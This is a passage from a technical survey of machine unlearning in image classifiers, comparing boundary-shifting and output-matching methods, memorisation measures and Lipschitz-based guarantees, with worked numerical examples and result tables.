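The attack got weaker on every task, and accuracy held up well on all but emotion, where it fell by 9 points. Choi and Na treat accuracy above the retrained network's as a success. For the three attributes, retraining excluded two-fifths of the photographs, so DLFD's extra 4 points of accuracy probably come partly from what the network learned from the forgotten people. That influence is useful to the developer, but retraining would have removed it.

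DLFD and the alignment methods mostly address different tasks. A network retrained without a class scatters that class's images among the other classes, so unlearning a class means moving its images closer to the retained ones. When the task is to forget particular people, their images already share clusters with those of retained people of the same age. They differ from images of unseen people because the network trained on them, and DLFD is designed to make them less similar to the retained group.

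But a retrained network would still put a forgotten 30-year-old among the retained 30-year-olds. If DLFD separated the two groups completely, the forgotten people would form their own group, and an attacker could recognise them again. DLFD's classification loss and stopping rule limit this risk. Choi and Na acknowledge that their method still struggles with heavily overlapping features, and such overlap is likely when forgotten and retained people look alike.

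When a whole class is forgotten, the two aims do conflict. After *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026) removed airplanes from a network, the centres of most other classes were farther from the airplane centre than before, and the ship centre was 24% farther. *POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025) removes the forgotten class's direction from the features. In an idealised network, this sends every image of the class to the origin, where the remaining classes are equally likely. However, a network retrained without trucks classifies 69% of them as automobiles.

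Unlearning can also move the groups too close together. On a normalised scale, *CoUn* reports that forgotten trucks were 0.93 from the automobile centre in the original network and 0.90 in the retrained one. Further training reduced the distance to 0.86 and the CoUn method reduced it to 0.87, so both left the trucks closer to the automobile centre than retraining did.

### Feature distance and distance to the boundary

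None of these measures determines an image's distance to the decision boundary. The last layer is linear, so the formula for linear classifiers gives that distance in feature space. The distance depends on the layer's weights and offsets as well as the features. In the two-feature example, the retained subspace is the horizontal axis. Suppose the boundary is the vertical line at 2. Forgotten images at $(2.1, 0)$ and $(9, 0)$ both have an alignment of 1, but one is 0.1 from the boundary and the other is 7 from it. Images at $(2.1, 0)$ and $(2.1, 10)$ are 10 apart, but both are 0.1 from the boundary.

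The boundary can also move while the features stay fixed. When Seo and colleagues retrained only the last layer on retained images, accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class fell from 92.9% to zero, but the alignment stayed at 0.34. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) points out that lowering a class's offset makes the network less likely to predict it, even if its features remain largely intact.

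If the last layer is fixed, a forgotten image that is close to a particular retained image inside the network, rather than merely in the same subspace, is at a similar distance from the decision boundary. For example, if the retained image is 2 units from the boundary and the forgotten image is within 0.3 units of the retained image, the forgotten image must be between 1.7 and 2.3 units from the boundary and gets the same label.

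Distances to class centres are enough when the network picks the class with the nearest centre. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, explain that networks approach this rule late in training, as part of a pattern called neural collapse. The boundary between two classes then lies halfway between their centres $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$, and an image with features $\phi$ on the side of class $i$ is

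$$\frac{\|\phi - \mu_j\|^2 - \|\phi - \mu_i\|^2}{2\|\mu_i - \mu_j\|}$$

from it. If the centres are 4 apart and the image is on the line between them, 1 from the first and 3 from the second, the distance is $(9 - 1)/8 = 1$. Unlearning can break this rule for the very class it removes. After random-label unlearning of one CIFAR-10 class, Gao and colleagues' network assigned no images to that class, although the nearest-centre rule still put 80% of them there.

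These distances are between features, not images. As with the margin, a Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on the corresponding distances in input space, but the true distances may be much larger.

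## Matching outputs instead

Almost every test of unlearning uses only a model's outputs. Accuracy depends on the predicted classes, membership attacks use confidences or labels, and even an attacker who estimates distance to the boundary does so by checking when the label changes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny concludes that similarity to a retrained model's predictions should drive the design of unlearning methods, and presents AMUN as one way to achieve this. But if similar predictions are the goal, a developer could train the network directly towards the outputs a retrained model would give, instead of moving the boundary.

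A network that matched the retrained model's outputs at every input would also have the same decision boundary. It would achieve everything a boundary method aims for, without searching for adversarial examples.

Output targets would also show when to stop. A method that raises the error on forgotten examples should raise it only as far as retraining would, but the developer doesn't know how far that is, and it differs between examples. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call this the missing targets problem in *Attribute-to-Delete*. They tracked individual CIFAR-10 images through an earlier method and found that the network's outputs on many of them came close to the retrained model's outputs and then overshot them. This happened at different times for different images, so no single stopping point suited them all. The outputs on some forgotten images shouldn't change at all, because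 the network learns the same thing from similar retained images. And the network should get worse at some retained images, because similar images have been forgotten.

### A loss that can reach its minimum

The usual measure of how far a network's output probabilities $q$ are from a target $p$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

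This loss is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. During training, the push on the score of class $k$ is $p_k - q_k$. If the target for "dog" is 0.8 and the network gives it 0.7, training raises the dog score with a push of 0.1. If the network gives it 0.9, training lowers the score with an equally strong push. By contrast, the push towards Boundary Shrink's hard labels never reaches zero.

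The loss is therefore the easy part. The methods differ mainly in where they get the target.

### Early targets: an untrained network and the original one

Bad Teacher, published in 2023, trains the network to copy an untrained one on the forget set. An untrained network has learned nothing from either the forgotten or the retained examples, so its outputs are nothing like a retrained model's. *RULER* (2026) tested an adapted version of Bad Teacher on tabular data. The adapted version passed the tests on outputs, but with 1% of the records removed, it pushed the removed records farther from the retain set than four other approximate methods did.

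*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) introduced SCRUB, which trains a network to keep the KL divergence from the original network's outputs small on retained examples and large on forgotten ones. The divergence can grow without limit, so this objective doesn't specify what the outputs on forgotten examples should be.

SCRUB therefore has an optional "rewinding" step, which *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) describes. The developer saves a copy of the network after every epoch and sets aside unseen examples that resemble the forget set. After training, the developer measures the error on those unseen examples and goes back to the copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that value. This gives the forget set a sensible average error, but it can't correct individual examples whose error is too high or too low.

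### Predicting a retrained model's outputs

Georgiev and colleagues began with a thought experiment in which the developer has a retrained model's outputs for the forget set and a small sample of the retain set, but not its parameters. They asked whether the original network could learn from those outputs to match the retrained model on all other inputs.

They tried this with real retrained models on CIFAR-10 and a 17-class subset of ImageNet, minimising the squared difference between the two sets of scores instead of the KL divergence. They then compared 100 unlearned networks with 100 retrained ones by measuring, for each image, the KL divergence between the two groups' distributions of margins. A ruined network would fail this test. The unlearned networks came close to the retrained ones on forgotten, retained and unseen images, using less than 5% of the computation of full retraining.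 Partial retraining needed more than 60% to do as well on the forgotten images. A sample of about 4% of the training data was enough to represent the retained images.

This training must include the forgotten images. In a linear model with 100 examples and 400 parameters, matching the retrained model's outputs on retained examples alone made almost no progress, because nearly all of the necessary change lay in directions that the retained examples don't affect.

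In practice, of course, the developer doesn't have a retrained model's outputs. Georgiev and colleagues predict them with datamodels, simple formulas that estimate how a network's output would change with its training data. To build one for an image $x$, they train many networks on random subsets of the data and record each network's score for $x$. They then fit a linear regression that gives every training example $i$ a coefficient $\beta_i(x)$, its estimated contribution to the score. To predict the score after retraining, they start from the original network's score $f(x)$ and subtract the contributions of the forget set:

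$$h(x) = f(x) - \sum_{i \in D_f} \beta_i(x)$$

Suppose the original network gives a forgotten picture a score of 9 for "cat". The picture contributes 3, a near-duplicate in the forget set contributes 1.5, and a forgotten picture of a dog contributes −0.5. These contributions total 4, so the predicted score without the forget set is $9 - 4 = 5$. If the near-duplicate were in the retain set, the prediction would be 6.5, because the network could still learn from it. The full method, datamodel matching, calculates these predictions for the forget set and a sample of the retain set, then trains the original network to match them.

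When the researchers counted only each image's contribution to its own score and ignored contributions from other images, the predictions got worse for forget sets of related images but not for a random forget set. A deletion request from one person is more likely to cover related images than a random set.

Datamodel matching came close to the quality of full retraining and did better than the other methods in the comparison. It was less accurate for a minority of retained and unseen images, especially retained ones. The researchers suspect that the extra training undid some of the network's original overfitting, which a retrained model would still have.

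The main drawback is the computation needed to estimate the datamodels. Georgiev and colleagues tried regressions based on 1,000 to 40,000 trained networks. They left this computation out of the comparison because the developer does it once and can reuse the results for later requests. For a single request, retraining one network would take far less computation. A faster estimator called TRAK used about a thousandth of the computation and still beat the earlier methods, but even the most efficient estimators need at least roughly as much computation as training the original model. The approach therefore makes sense for a developer who expects many requests, although the datamodels may need recalibrating after a while.

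*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) takes its targets from a separate teacher network. Small teachers worked about as well as a full-sized one. A teacher built on the original network's internal representations did not work, because those representations already encode the forgotten data.

### Masking the forgotten class

*Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless takes its target from the original network. It masks the forgotten class's probability in the output of a frozen copy, as Seo and colleagues' output loss does. The method, DELETE, removes whole classes and needs only the forget set.

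Suppose the frozen network assigns a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for truck. Masking "cat" leaves 0.08 and 0.02. Dividing each by their sum, 0.10, gives a target of 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for truck. The unlearning network then trains to minimise the KL divergence from this target.

Zhou and colleagues split the loss into two parts. If $u$ is the forgotten class, and $\hat{p}$ and $\hat{q}$ are the target and the output rescaled over the remaining classes, then

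$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = -\log(1 - q_u) + \mathrm{KL}(\hat{p} \,\|\, \hat{q}).$$

The first term falls as the network stops predicting the forgotten class. The second keeps the remaining classes in proportion.

Boundary Shrink's loss has the same form. If its altered copy of the cat picture lands among the dogs, it trains the network on the hard label "dog", which is the target dog 1, truck 0. Before training, the two losses are:

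| Target | Forgetting term | Proportion term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked: dog 0.8, truck 0.2 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Hard label: dog 1, truck 0 | 2.30 | 0.22 | 2.53 |

Boundary Shrink is also an output-matching method, although it finds its target by searching for the boundary. Boundary Shrink and DELETE both train the network to stop predicting "cat", but Boundary Shrink takes only the name of one class from the original network, while DELETE takes the relative probabilities of all the remaining classes. A hard label such as "dog" gives the other classes the wrong supervision, because the probabilities must add up to 1, so pushing "dog" towards 1 pushes "truck" towards 0. Zhou and colleagues say, less accurately, that a hard label leaves the other classes without supervision.

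They tested the two parts of the target separately by removing one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18. They first left some of the forgotten class's probability in place. With a quarter of it left, the network still recognised 37% of unseen images from that class, and with half left it recognised 77%. Accuracy on the other classes stayed near 95%. Then they masked the class fully but flattened the proportions among the other classes' probabilities. Accuracy on the forgotten class stayed at 0%, but accuracy on the other classes fell from 95% to 77%, and to 19% with stronger flattening. The proportions therefore hold information that the network relies on to classify the remaining classes.

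With the standard target, accuracy on unseen images of the remaining classes was 95.03%, compared with 95.20% after retraining. When the researchers removed 20 classes of CIFAR-100, the figures were 79.30% and 80.35%. They also used DELETE on a network that labels every pixel in an image. After they removed the class "dog", the network labelled dogs as similar animals, such as cats or cows, as the retrained network did.

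DELETE's target can assign nearly full confidence to a wrong class, based on the ratio between two tiny probabilities. If the original network gives a training image probabilities of 0.9999 for cat, 0.000099 for dog and 0.000001 for truck, masking cat raises dog to 0.99. Like Boundary Shrink, DELETE is unsuitable for random-sample unlearning.

### Reweighting by similarity

Masking assumes that the remaining classes would keep their proportions if the network had never seen the forgotten class. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that this assumption doesn't hold on CIFAR-10. When they removed automobiles or frogs, the retrained network concentrated its predictions on a few similar classes much more than the masked outputs did.

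A plausible reason is that the original network had to tell automobiles from trucks, so it learned to give automobiles a low truck score. A network that has never seen an automobile had no reason to learn this.

The researchers' method, Tilted REWeighting (TREW), corrects the masked probabilities $\tilde{p}_k$ using a score $s_k$ for each remaining class's similarity to the forgotten one:

$$q^*_k = \frac{\tilde{p}_k \, e^{\beta s_k}}{\sum_j \tilde{p}_j \, e^{\beta s_j}}$$

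The similarity scores come from the angles between the classes' weight vectors in the original network's last layer, and they add up to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction, and at $\beta = 0$ only masking remains. The corrected distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original output among all distributions over the remaining classes with the same average similarity.

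To continue the example, suppose the similarity to "cat" is 0.55 for "dog" and 0.45 for "truck", and $\beta$ is 10, the researchers' usual setting. The ratio of dog to truck was 4 to 1 after masking. Reweighting multiplies it by $e^{10 \times 0.1} = 2.72$, which makes it almost 11 to 1. These are the targets that different methods would use for the same picture, with the untrained network's output idealised as an even split:

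| Source of the target | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Boundary Shrink's label | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Masked output | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Masked and reweighted output | 0 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Reweighting can also move the boundary by changing which class wins. After masking, "dog" beats "truck" wherever its original score was higher, so the new boundary continues the line where the two scores were already equal. After reweighting, "dog" also wins where its score was lower by less than $\beta(s_{dog} - s_{truck})$, which is 1 in this example. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues illustrate this with three classes in the plane, where masking misplaces the boundary between the two remaining classes and reweighting moves it to match the retrained model's.

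They trained the network on these targets for the forget set and on the correct labels for the retain set. To see whether forgotten automobiles now resembled trucks, they used a small classifier that recognises trucks by their truck score. It classified 90.1% of automobiles as trucks in the retrained network, 47.2% with masking alone and 82.1% with $\beta = 10$. Because this experiment also used the retain set, the 47.2% is a result for DELETE's target, not for DELETE itself. Setting $\beta$ to 20 raised the share to 98.6%, above the retrained network's, but lowered accuracy on the remaining classes from 94% to 78%.

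The correction is milder in practice than in the example. With equal similarities, each of the nine remaining classes would have a weight of 0.11, and at the usual setting the weight for "truck" is only 0.15. Even this small change has a large effect. The best $\beta$ depends on a retrained model that the developer doesn't have, but the researchers prove that any positive value up to the best one gives a better match than masking, provided that retraining favours similar classes.

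They also tried calculating similarities separately for each image, but the match with the retrained network got worse. Their explanation is that retraining moves a forgotten class towards its neighbours more or less as a whole.

### Using unseen data as the target

When the forget set doesn't cover a whole class, unseen images of the same class can supply the target, as in *FaLW*. Its bell curves, with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, cover only the probability $p$ of the true class, so they don't give a full target distribution. Instead, they determine how strongly an existing unlearning method acts on each image:

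$$w = 1 + \mathrm{sign}(z)\,\tanh(|z|)^{1/B}, \qquad z = \frac{p - \mu}{\sigma}$$

With an average of 0.75, a standard deviation of 0.10 and $B = 1$, a forgotten cat at 0.95 has a weight of 1.96, so unlearning acts on it almost twice as strongly as usual. At 0.55, the weight is 0.04 and unlearning nearly stops. At exactly 0.75, the weight is 1, so unlearning still acts at its normal strength even though the image already looks like an unseen one. Training on the retain set has to balance this effect.

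The factor $B$ is larger for classes with few forgotten images, which makes their weights react faster. If $z$ is 0.5, the weight is 1.46 with $B = 1$ and 1.68 with $B = 2$.

These adjustments matter because real deletion requests can be very uneven. *FaLW* removed 30% of CIFAR-100 from a ResNet-18, with forget sets that ranged from balanced to heavily concentrated on certain classes. It compared the results with SalUn, which changes only the parameters most relevant to the forget set. The table shows accuracy on the forget set, in percent:

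| Forget set | Retrained | SalUn | *FaLW* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 59.11 | 56.93 | 59.09 |
| Moderately uneven | 50.36 | 48.47 | 50.76 |
| Very uneven | 19.30 | 21.75 | 19.69 |
| Extremely uneven | 1.82 | 4.79 | 2.96 |

The retrained model's accuracy presumably falls so far because an uneven forget set takes most of the images of some classes, making the task close to class unlearning. SalUn forgets too much when the forget set is balanced and too little when it is very uneven. *FaLW* stays closer to retraining in every row. However, its unseen images are a less reliable guide when the forget set is very uneven, because the averages come from the network being changed. At first, that network still recognises unseen images of a class that a retrained model would hardly recognise.

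### What a target on the forget set leaves open

Matching outputs everywhere would determine the boundary, but these methods match them only at the images they train on. Suppose the target for a forgotten image is 88% for its own class and only one rival class matters, which corresponds to a gap of 2 between their scores. If the gap shrinks by 5 per unit of distance in one network and by 20 in another, the boundary is 0.4 away in the first and 0.1 away in the second. Both networks match the target perfectly, so they have the same loss despite the different distances.

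The same applies when the target is a different class. A network can output exactly 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for truck on a forgotten cat image, and still classify a slightly altered copy as a cat. AMUN, by contrast, sets the label at a nearby point but not the network's confidence on the original image.

Georgiev and colleagues found that matching carried over to images outside the training sample, so matching outputs on the chosen images also constrains the network elsewhere. But they tested this on ordinary photographs, which include hardly any adversarial examples, and the nearest point on the boundary is usually an adversarial example.

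### Two "distances" that are not distances to a boundary

In unlearning research, "distance" can refer to a difference between models' outputs rather than an example's distance from a decision boundary. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports a "forget distance" and a "retain distance" for unlearned models. These are the average KL divergences between the retrained model's outputs and the unlearned model's outputs on the forget set and the retain set, respectively. An unlearned model that exactly matched the retrained model's outputs would score zero on both.

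For example, if a retrained model gives two classes 0.7 and 0.3 and an unlearned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.15. Both models predict the same class and could have identical boundaries.

Zhang and colleagues calculated these distances in an artificial two-class problem with 200 forgotten and 1,000 retained examples. Raising the error on the forget set brought the forget distance below 0.005, but the retain distance kept growing as training continued. Their method pushes down the probability of each forgotten answer, and the push weakens as that probability falls. At the method's simplest setting, the push relative to plain error-raising drops to 18% of its initial strength once the answer is a tenth as likely as in the original model. This slows the damage, but how much the push weakens depends on the original model's probability rather than a prediction of the retrained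 model's.

### Why language models are usually treated through outputs

Zhang and colleagues designed their method for language models, where it's much harder to say what moving a boundary would mean. A language model is technically a classifier, but at every step it chooses from a fixed list of tens of thousands of words and word fragments. A boundary between "big" and "large" is weak evidence of what the model remembers. Many different sentences can express the same fact, so there is no single wrong class to move a forgotten answer into. The input is also text, which can't vary by tiny amounts as a pixel's value can.

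Output losses need none of this. Zhang and colleagues list common ones that raise the error on the text to be forgotten, train the model to give a substitute answer such as "I don't know", or keep its word probabilities on other text close to the original model's. Some researchers instead change a language model's internal representations.

The missing targets problem remains. In an informal introduction to datamodel matching, Georgiev, Park and colleagues point out that a model that had never read *Harry Potter* might still complete an ordinary sentence from it about someone making telephone calls and shouting, so the target probability for that sentence should be above zero. Datamodels could in principle predict the right value, but they need a separate estimate for every class score, which is manageable with ten classes but takes a great deal of computation with a whole vocabulary.

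## Does distance to the boundary show what was learned?

Methods that move the decision boundary assume that an example's distance from the boundary shows how much the network relied on that example, and that the network's scores change smoothly. They also assume that a local change brings the network closer to a retrained one, and that the nearest wrong class is the one a retrained network would predict.

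### Which predictions change after retraining

Yoo and colleagues compared the original and retrained networks' confidence in each forgotten image. Retraining changed little for the images in which the original network had been most confident, and more for the rest. The original network had classified almost every forgotten image correctly, so almost all of the retrained network's errors were changed predictions. Most of these errors were on images in which the original network had low confidence. However, the images that stayed correct were spread evenly over the range of confidence, so many low-confidence images were still classified correctly.

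This seems to conflict with membership inference, which treats a large distance from the boundary as a sign of training. An invented example shows how both can be true:

| Image | Margin after training on it | Margin after retraining without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Unusual cat | 3 | −1 | 4 |

Training on either cat raises its margin, which an attack can detect. But the unusual cat has the smaller margin, and its classification depends more on whether it was in the training data.

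Researchers call this dependence "memorisation". *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives a common definition, which is the probability that a network classifies an example correctly after training on it, minus the same probability after training on everything else. If 99 of 100 networks recognise the unusual cat after training on it and 30 of 100 do without it, its score is 0.69. Measuring this directly requires training many networks. Earlier research found that a network's average confidence on an example during training correlates with memorisation, and Yoo and colleagues argue that ranking images by the network's final confidence is enough to find the vulnerable ones.

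Their method, PeriUn, therefore passes only the least confident forgotten images to an existing unlearning method. It records the original network's confidence $c_i$ in each forgotten image, and the developer chooses a share $\alpha$ to unlearn. The threshold $\tau$ is the confidence below which that share of the images falls, and the new forget set is

$$D_f^{new} = \{x_i \in D_f : c_i \le \tau\}.$$

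For example, if five images have confidences of 0.62, 0.80, 0.97, 0.995 and 0.999 and $\alpha$ is 40%, PeriUn selects the first two.

Yoo and colleagues measured success with an agreement score called Tug-of-War. With accuracies written as fractions and a star marking the retrained model, it is

$$100\,(1 - |FA - FA^*|)(1 - |RA - RA^*|)(1 - |TA - TA^*|).$$

A score of 100 means that all three accuracies match those of the retrained network. On TinyImageNet with VGG16, SalUn's accuracies on forget, retain and test images were 35.64%, 99.97% and 58.00%, compared with 59.90%, 99.98% and 60.28% after retraining. Its score is therefore $100 \times 0.7574 \times 0.9999 \times 0.9772 = 74.0$. Nearly all of the shortfall arises because SalUn makes the network misclassify too many forgotten images. PeriUn's accuracy on the forget set was 62.94%, and its score was 22 points higher than SalUn's.

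| Dataset and network | Forgotten images the retrained model misclassifies (%) | Score: SalUn | Score: SalUn with PeriUn | Best share to unlearn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 7.5 | 96.77 | 97.92 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 94.58 | 97.78 | 30 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 35.8 | 89.39 | 97.55 | 50 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | 40.1 | 74.01 | 96.05 | 50 |

The researchers tried shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 100%. In every row, the best share is the smallest one that covers all the images the retrained model would get wrong. Selecting too few images can be worse than selecting all of them. On CIFAR-100, for example, a share of 10% lowered the score to 84.14. A developer could probably choose a good share without a retrained model, because the error rate on forgotten images after retraining is close to the original network's error rate on unseen images.

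The same pattern exposes a weakness in the score, which depends on how many forgotten images the network misclassifies, not on which ones. Unlearning a random 30% might therefore score almost as well. A comparison of individual images is better evidence for PeriUn, though it covered only 15 images per setup. SalUn alone made the network misclassify some of the forgotten images that the original network had been most confident about, while PeriUn and retraining tended to leave those predictions correct.

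Skipping images that the model classifies confidently may also leave traces of training. On CIFAR-100, the researchers' membership score was 46.07 after retraining, 91.79 after SalUn and 33.84 after SalUn with PeriUn. If the score has its usual meaning, the percentage of forgotten images that the attack classifies as unseen, then SalUn's was too high and PeriUn's too low compared with retraining. PeriUn's score was too low in all four setups, as we would expect if some of the images it skipped still looked like training data.

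PeriUn helped random-label unlearning even more, raising its score on CIFAR-100 from 59.33 to 95.65. It made almost no difference to the baseline that raises the model's error on the forget set. Yoo and colleagues think this is because that baseline disturbs the network's features as a whole. But the baseline had also left accuracy on the forget set above 97% in every setup, so there was little over-unlearning for PeriUn to prevent.

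### Are examples near the boundary memorised more?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning*, argue that a network memorises examples near the boundary more strongly and forgets them less fully. They define the strength of memorisation as the size of the parameter change needed to remove an example $z$, which they estimate as

$$M(z) = \|H^{-1} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z; \theta_0)\|.$$

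Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\theta_0$ are the original parameters, and $H$ describes how the average training loss curves around them. They then drop $H$ and use only the length of the gradient. With two classes, the slope of the loss with respect to the score is one minus the probability of the true class. This slope is 0.1 for an image classified with 90% confidence and 0.001 for one classified with 99.9%, so the first image appears to be memorised about 100 times as strongly.

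They argue that treating all forgotten images alike causes two problems. First, the images near the boundary remain partly learned. These images dominate the average gradient, but its direction suits none of them exactly, and the learning rate has to stay small to protect the retain set. Second, the resulting parameter change is large enough to disturb the confident images, which needed little change.

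The paper presents this as a theorem, but the proof describes informally what often happens and does not bound either effect. Dropping $H$ is also a strong simplification, because two gradients of the same length can require very different parameter changes if the loss is flatter in one direction than the other. The half of the argument about confident images is better supported, because Yoo and colleagues saw SalUn change predictions that retraining preserved.

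Li and colleagues' method, GSUO, trains the two kinds of image towards different targets. For a confident image, it mixes the original output $p_0$ with an even split over the $K$ classes:

$$p_{target} = \alpha\, p_0 + (1 - \alpha)\tfrac{1}{K}$$

With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.8$, a probability of 0.99 becomes $0.792 + 0.02 = 0.812$, so the predicted label stays the same but the confidence falls. For an image near the boundary, the target is the output for the wrong class whose centre is nearest in the network's internal feature space. The method then continues ordinary training on the retain set.

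These are the results for a random forget set from CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, in percent:

| Treatment of forgotten images | Forget | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 97.38 | 80.87 |
| All treated as confident | 95.62 | 82.59 |
| All treated as near the boundary | 98.80 | 83.73 |
| Treated separately | 82.25 | 82.08 |

Only separate treatment brought accuracy on the forget set down to the level of unseen images. The third row is strange because accuracy on the forget set rose, although training every forgotten image towards a wrong class should lower it. The later training on retained images may have undone the effect. The experiment is some evidence for treating the two groups differently, but it doesn't measure how strongly the network memorised either of them.

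GSUO also left traces of training. A strong membership attack still distinguished forgotten images with an AUC of 74.9%. This was the lowest AUC among the approximate methods compared, but far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Researchers also disagree about whether memorisation makes forgetting harder. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* argues that memorised examples tend to be unusual and learned late, so removing them may take more steps. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) argues that stronger memorisation can make forgetting easier. It analyses whether unlearning updates carry the network away from its original parameters or stay trapped near them, in which case unlearning fails. Both could be right if a memorised image needs a larger change but has fewer similar images reinforcing its prediction.

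### Measured distance and the difficulty of unlearning

Yoo and colleagues used confidence as a stand-in for distance, as did Li and colleagues. Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, estimated the distance itself and found no clear correlation between it and how hard an image was to unlearn. They removed single images from ResNet-18 networks using four methods, including SalUn and SCRUB. Their main results are on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and they report similar trends on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits.

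One of their two estimates came from DeepFool. The other treated the network's last layer as a linear classifier and calculated

$$\min_k \frac{w_k^\top \phi(x) + b_k}{\|w_k\|},$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the image's features, and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and offset for class $k$. This is not the distance to a decision boundary. It measures how far the features are from the place where one class's score is zero, whereas a boundary is where two classes' scores are equal. Suppose two classes have perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, and an image scores 10 for one and 9 for the other. The formula gives 9, but the boundary is only $(10 - 9)/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$ away.

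The DeepFool estimate doesn't have this problem, and it showed no clear correlation either. But DeepFool can overestimate the distance. The researchers' table of correlations also leaves out both distance estimates, so their conclusion is based on plots.

The difficulty score combines how far the forgotten image's probability fell with how well the network still performed on test images. A high score means that the image was easy to unlearn, and calculating it requires no retrained model. On SVHN, the score's correlation with test accuracy after unlearning was at least 0.98 for three of the four methods, all except SalUn. For those three methods, a "difficult" image was therefore mostly one whose removal damaged the network's performance on other images.

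That is a different question from whether retraining would change the network's prediction for the image. A retrained network would still recognise a typical cat, so a good unlearning method should change that prediction very little. Forcing the network to misclassify the cat could do a lot of damage, which would make the image difficult by Rizwan and colleagues' measure, while PeriUn would leave the image alone. Rizwan and colleagues found no relation between difficulty and having many similar neighbours, although this example might suggest one.

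| Study | What it measured about each image | What it related this to |
|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues | Confidence | Changes after retraining |
| Li and colleagues | Confidence | Estimated change in parameters |
| Rizwan and colleagues | Estimated distance | Success and damage when unlearning one image |

These results don't contradict each other. Low confidence is a useful guide to which predictions retraining will change, but none of the three studies tests whether distance in input space is equally useful. A direct test would measure each input's distance to the boundary with a thorough search and compare it with how its prediction changes after retraining.

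Rizwan and colleagues also point out that boundary-based methods had succeeded mostly at removing whole classes or clusters, whereas a deletion request may concern a single image. AMUN has since succeeded at removing random samples, but in those experiments it removed thousands of images at once.

### How smoothness limits changes of label

In a smooth network, the margin guarantees a minimum distance to the boundary. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2025), in *Apollo*, derive a version of this guarantee that also allows for changes in the network's parameters, as part of an attack on unlearned networks. They assume that moving the image by one unit changes the margin by at most $L_x$, and that moving the parameters by one unit changes it by at most $L_\theta$. Write $m_\theta(x)$ for the margin of image $x$ under parameters $\theta$. After the parameters change to $\theta'$ and the image to $x'$,

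$$m_{\theta'}(x') \ge m_\theta(x) - L_\theta\|\theta' - \theta\| - L_x\|x' - x\|.$$

The label stays the same as long as the right-hand side is positive, which is the case whenever

$$\|x' - x\| < \frac{m_\theta(x) - L_\theta\|\theta' - \theta\|}{L_x}.$$

With a margin of 4, $L_x = 2$, $L_\theta = 1$ and a parameter change of 1, the radius is $(4 - 1)/2 = 1.5$. No image within 1.5 units of the original can have a different label after the change. If the margin is only 1, the radius is zero, so even the unaltered image could change label. Small parameter changes can therefore only affect the labels of images with small margins, which fits Yoo and colleagues' finding. To make the network misclassify the image with a margin of 4, a method must move the parameters by at least 4.

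For deep networks, this guarantee is often too weak to be useful. The simplest way to find $L_x$ is to multiply the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) says this calculation takes little compute but typically gives a loose bound. With 18 layers that can each double a difference, the product is $2^{18} = 262{,}144$, and a margin of 10 then guarantees a radius of only about 0.00004, even if the parameters don't change.

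The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that this kind of bound grows exponentially with depth, although the scores may change far more slowly around a particular image. A local constant gives a larger radius, but computing one exactly is practical only for small networks. A local constant also applies only in the region where it is known to hold. If $L_x = 2$ holds only within 1 unit of the image, the guarantee in the example stops at 1 instead of 1.5. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their condition may not hold everywhere and assume it only near the data and the decision boundaries.

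Even the smooth networks in the AMUN experiments may have a fairly large Lipschitz constant. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues kept each convolutional and fully connected layer from stretching the difference between two inputs by more than a factor of 1. But each of the eight blocks in a ResNet-18 adds its input back to its output, so each could still double the difference, and together they could stretch it by a factor of $2^8 = 256$.

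The parameter change is a bigger problem. Retraining begins from new random parameters, so the retrained network's parameters may be very far from the original's even if the two networks give similar outputs. For example, swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the parameters without changing any output. Tang and colleagues conclude that the parameter change could be anything from zero to infinity. The radius is more informative about brief fine-tuning, because the developer can measure how far the parameters moved.

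### Does a local change bring the network closer to retraining?

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues proved a theorem about when AMUN brings a network's parameters closer to those of a retrained one. It covers one forgotten image $x$ with label $y$, and an adversarial copy $x'$ at distance $\delta$ with the wrong label $y'$. Let $\theta_0$, $\theta'$ and $\theta_R$ be the parameters of the original, fine-tuned and retrained networks. Then

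$$\|\theta' - \theta_R\|^2 \le \|\theta_0 - \theta_R\|^2 + \frac{2}{\beta}(L\delta - C),$$

where

$$C = \ell(\theta_0; x', y) + \ell(\theta'; x', y') - \ell(\theta_R; x, y) - \ell(\theta_R; x', y').$$

Each $\ell$ is the loss of the network with the given parameters on the given image and label. The constant $L$ limits how fast the loss changes as the image changes, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters change.

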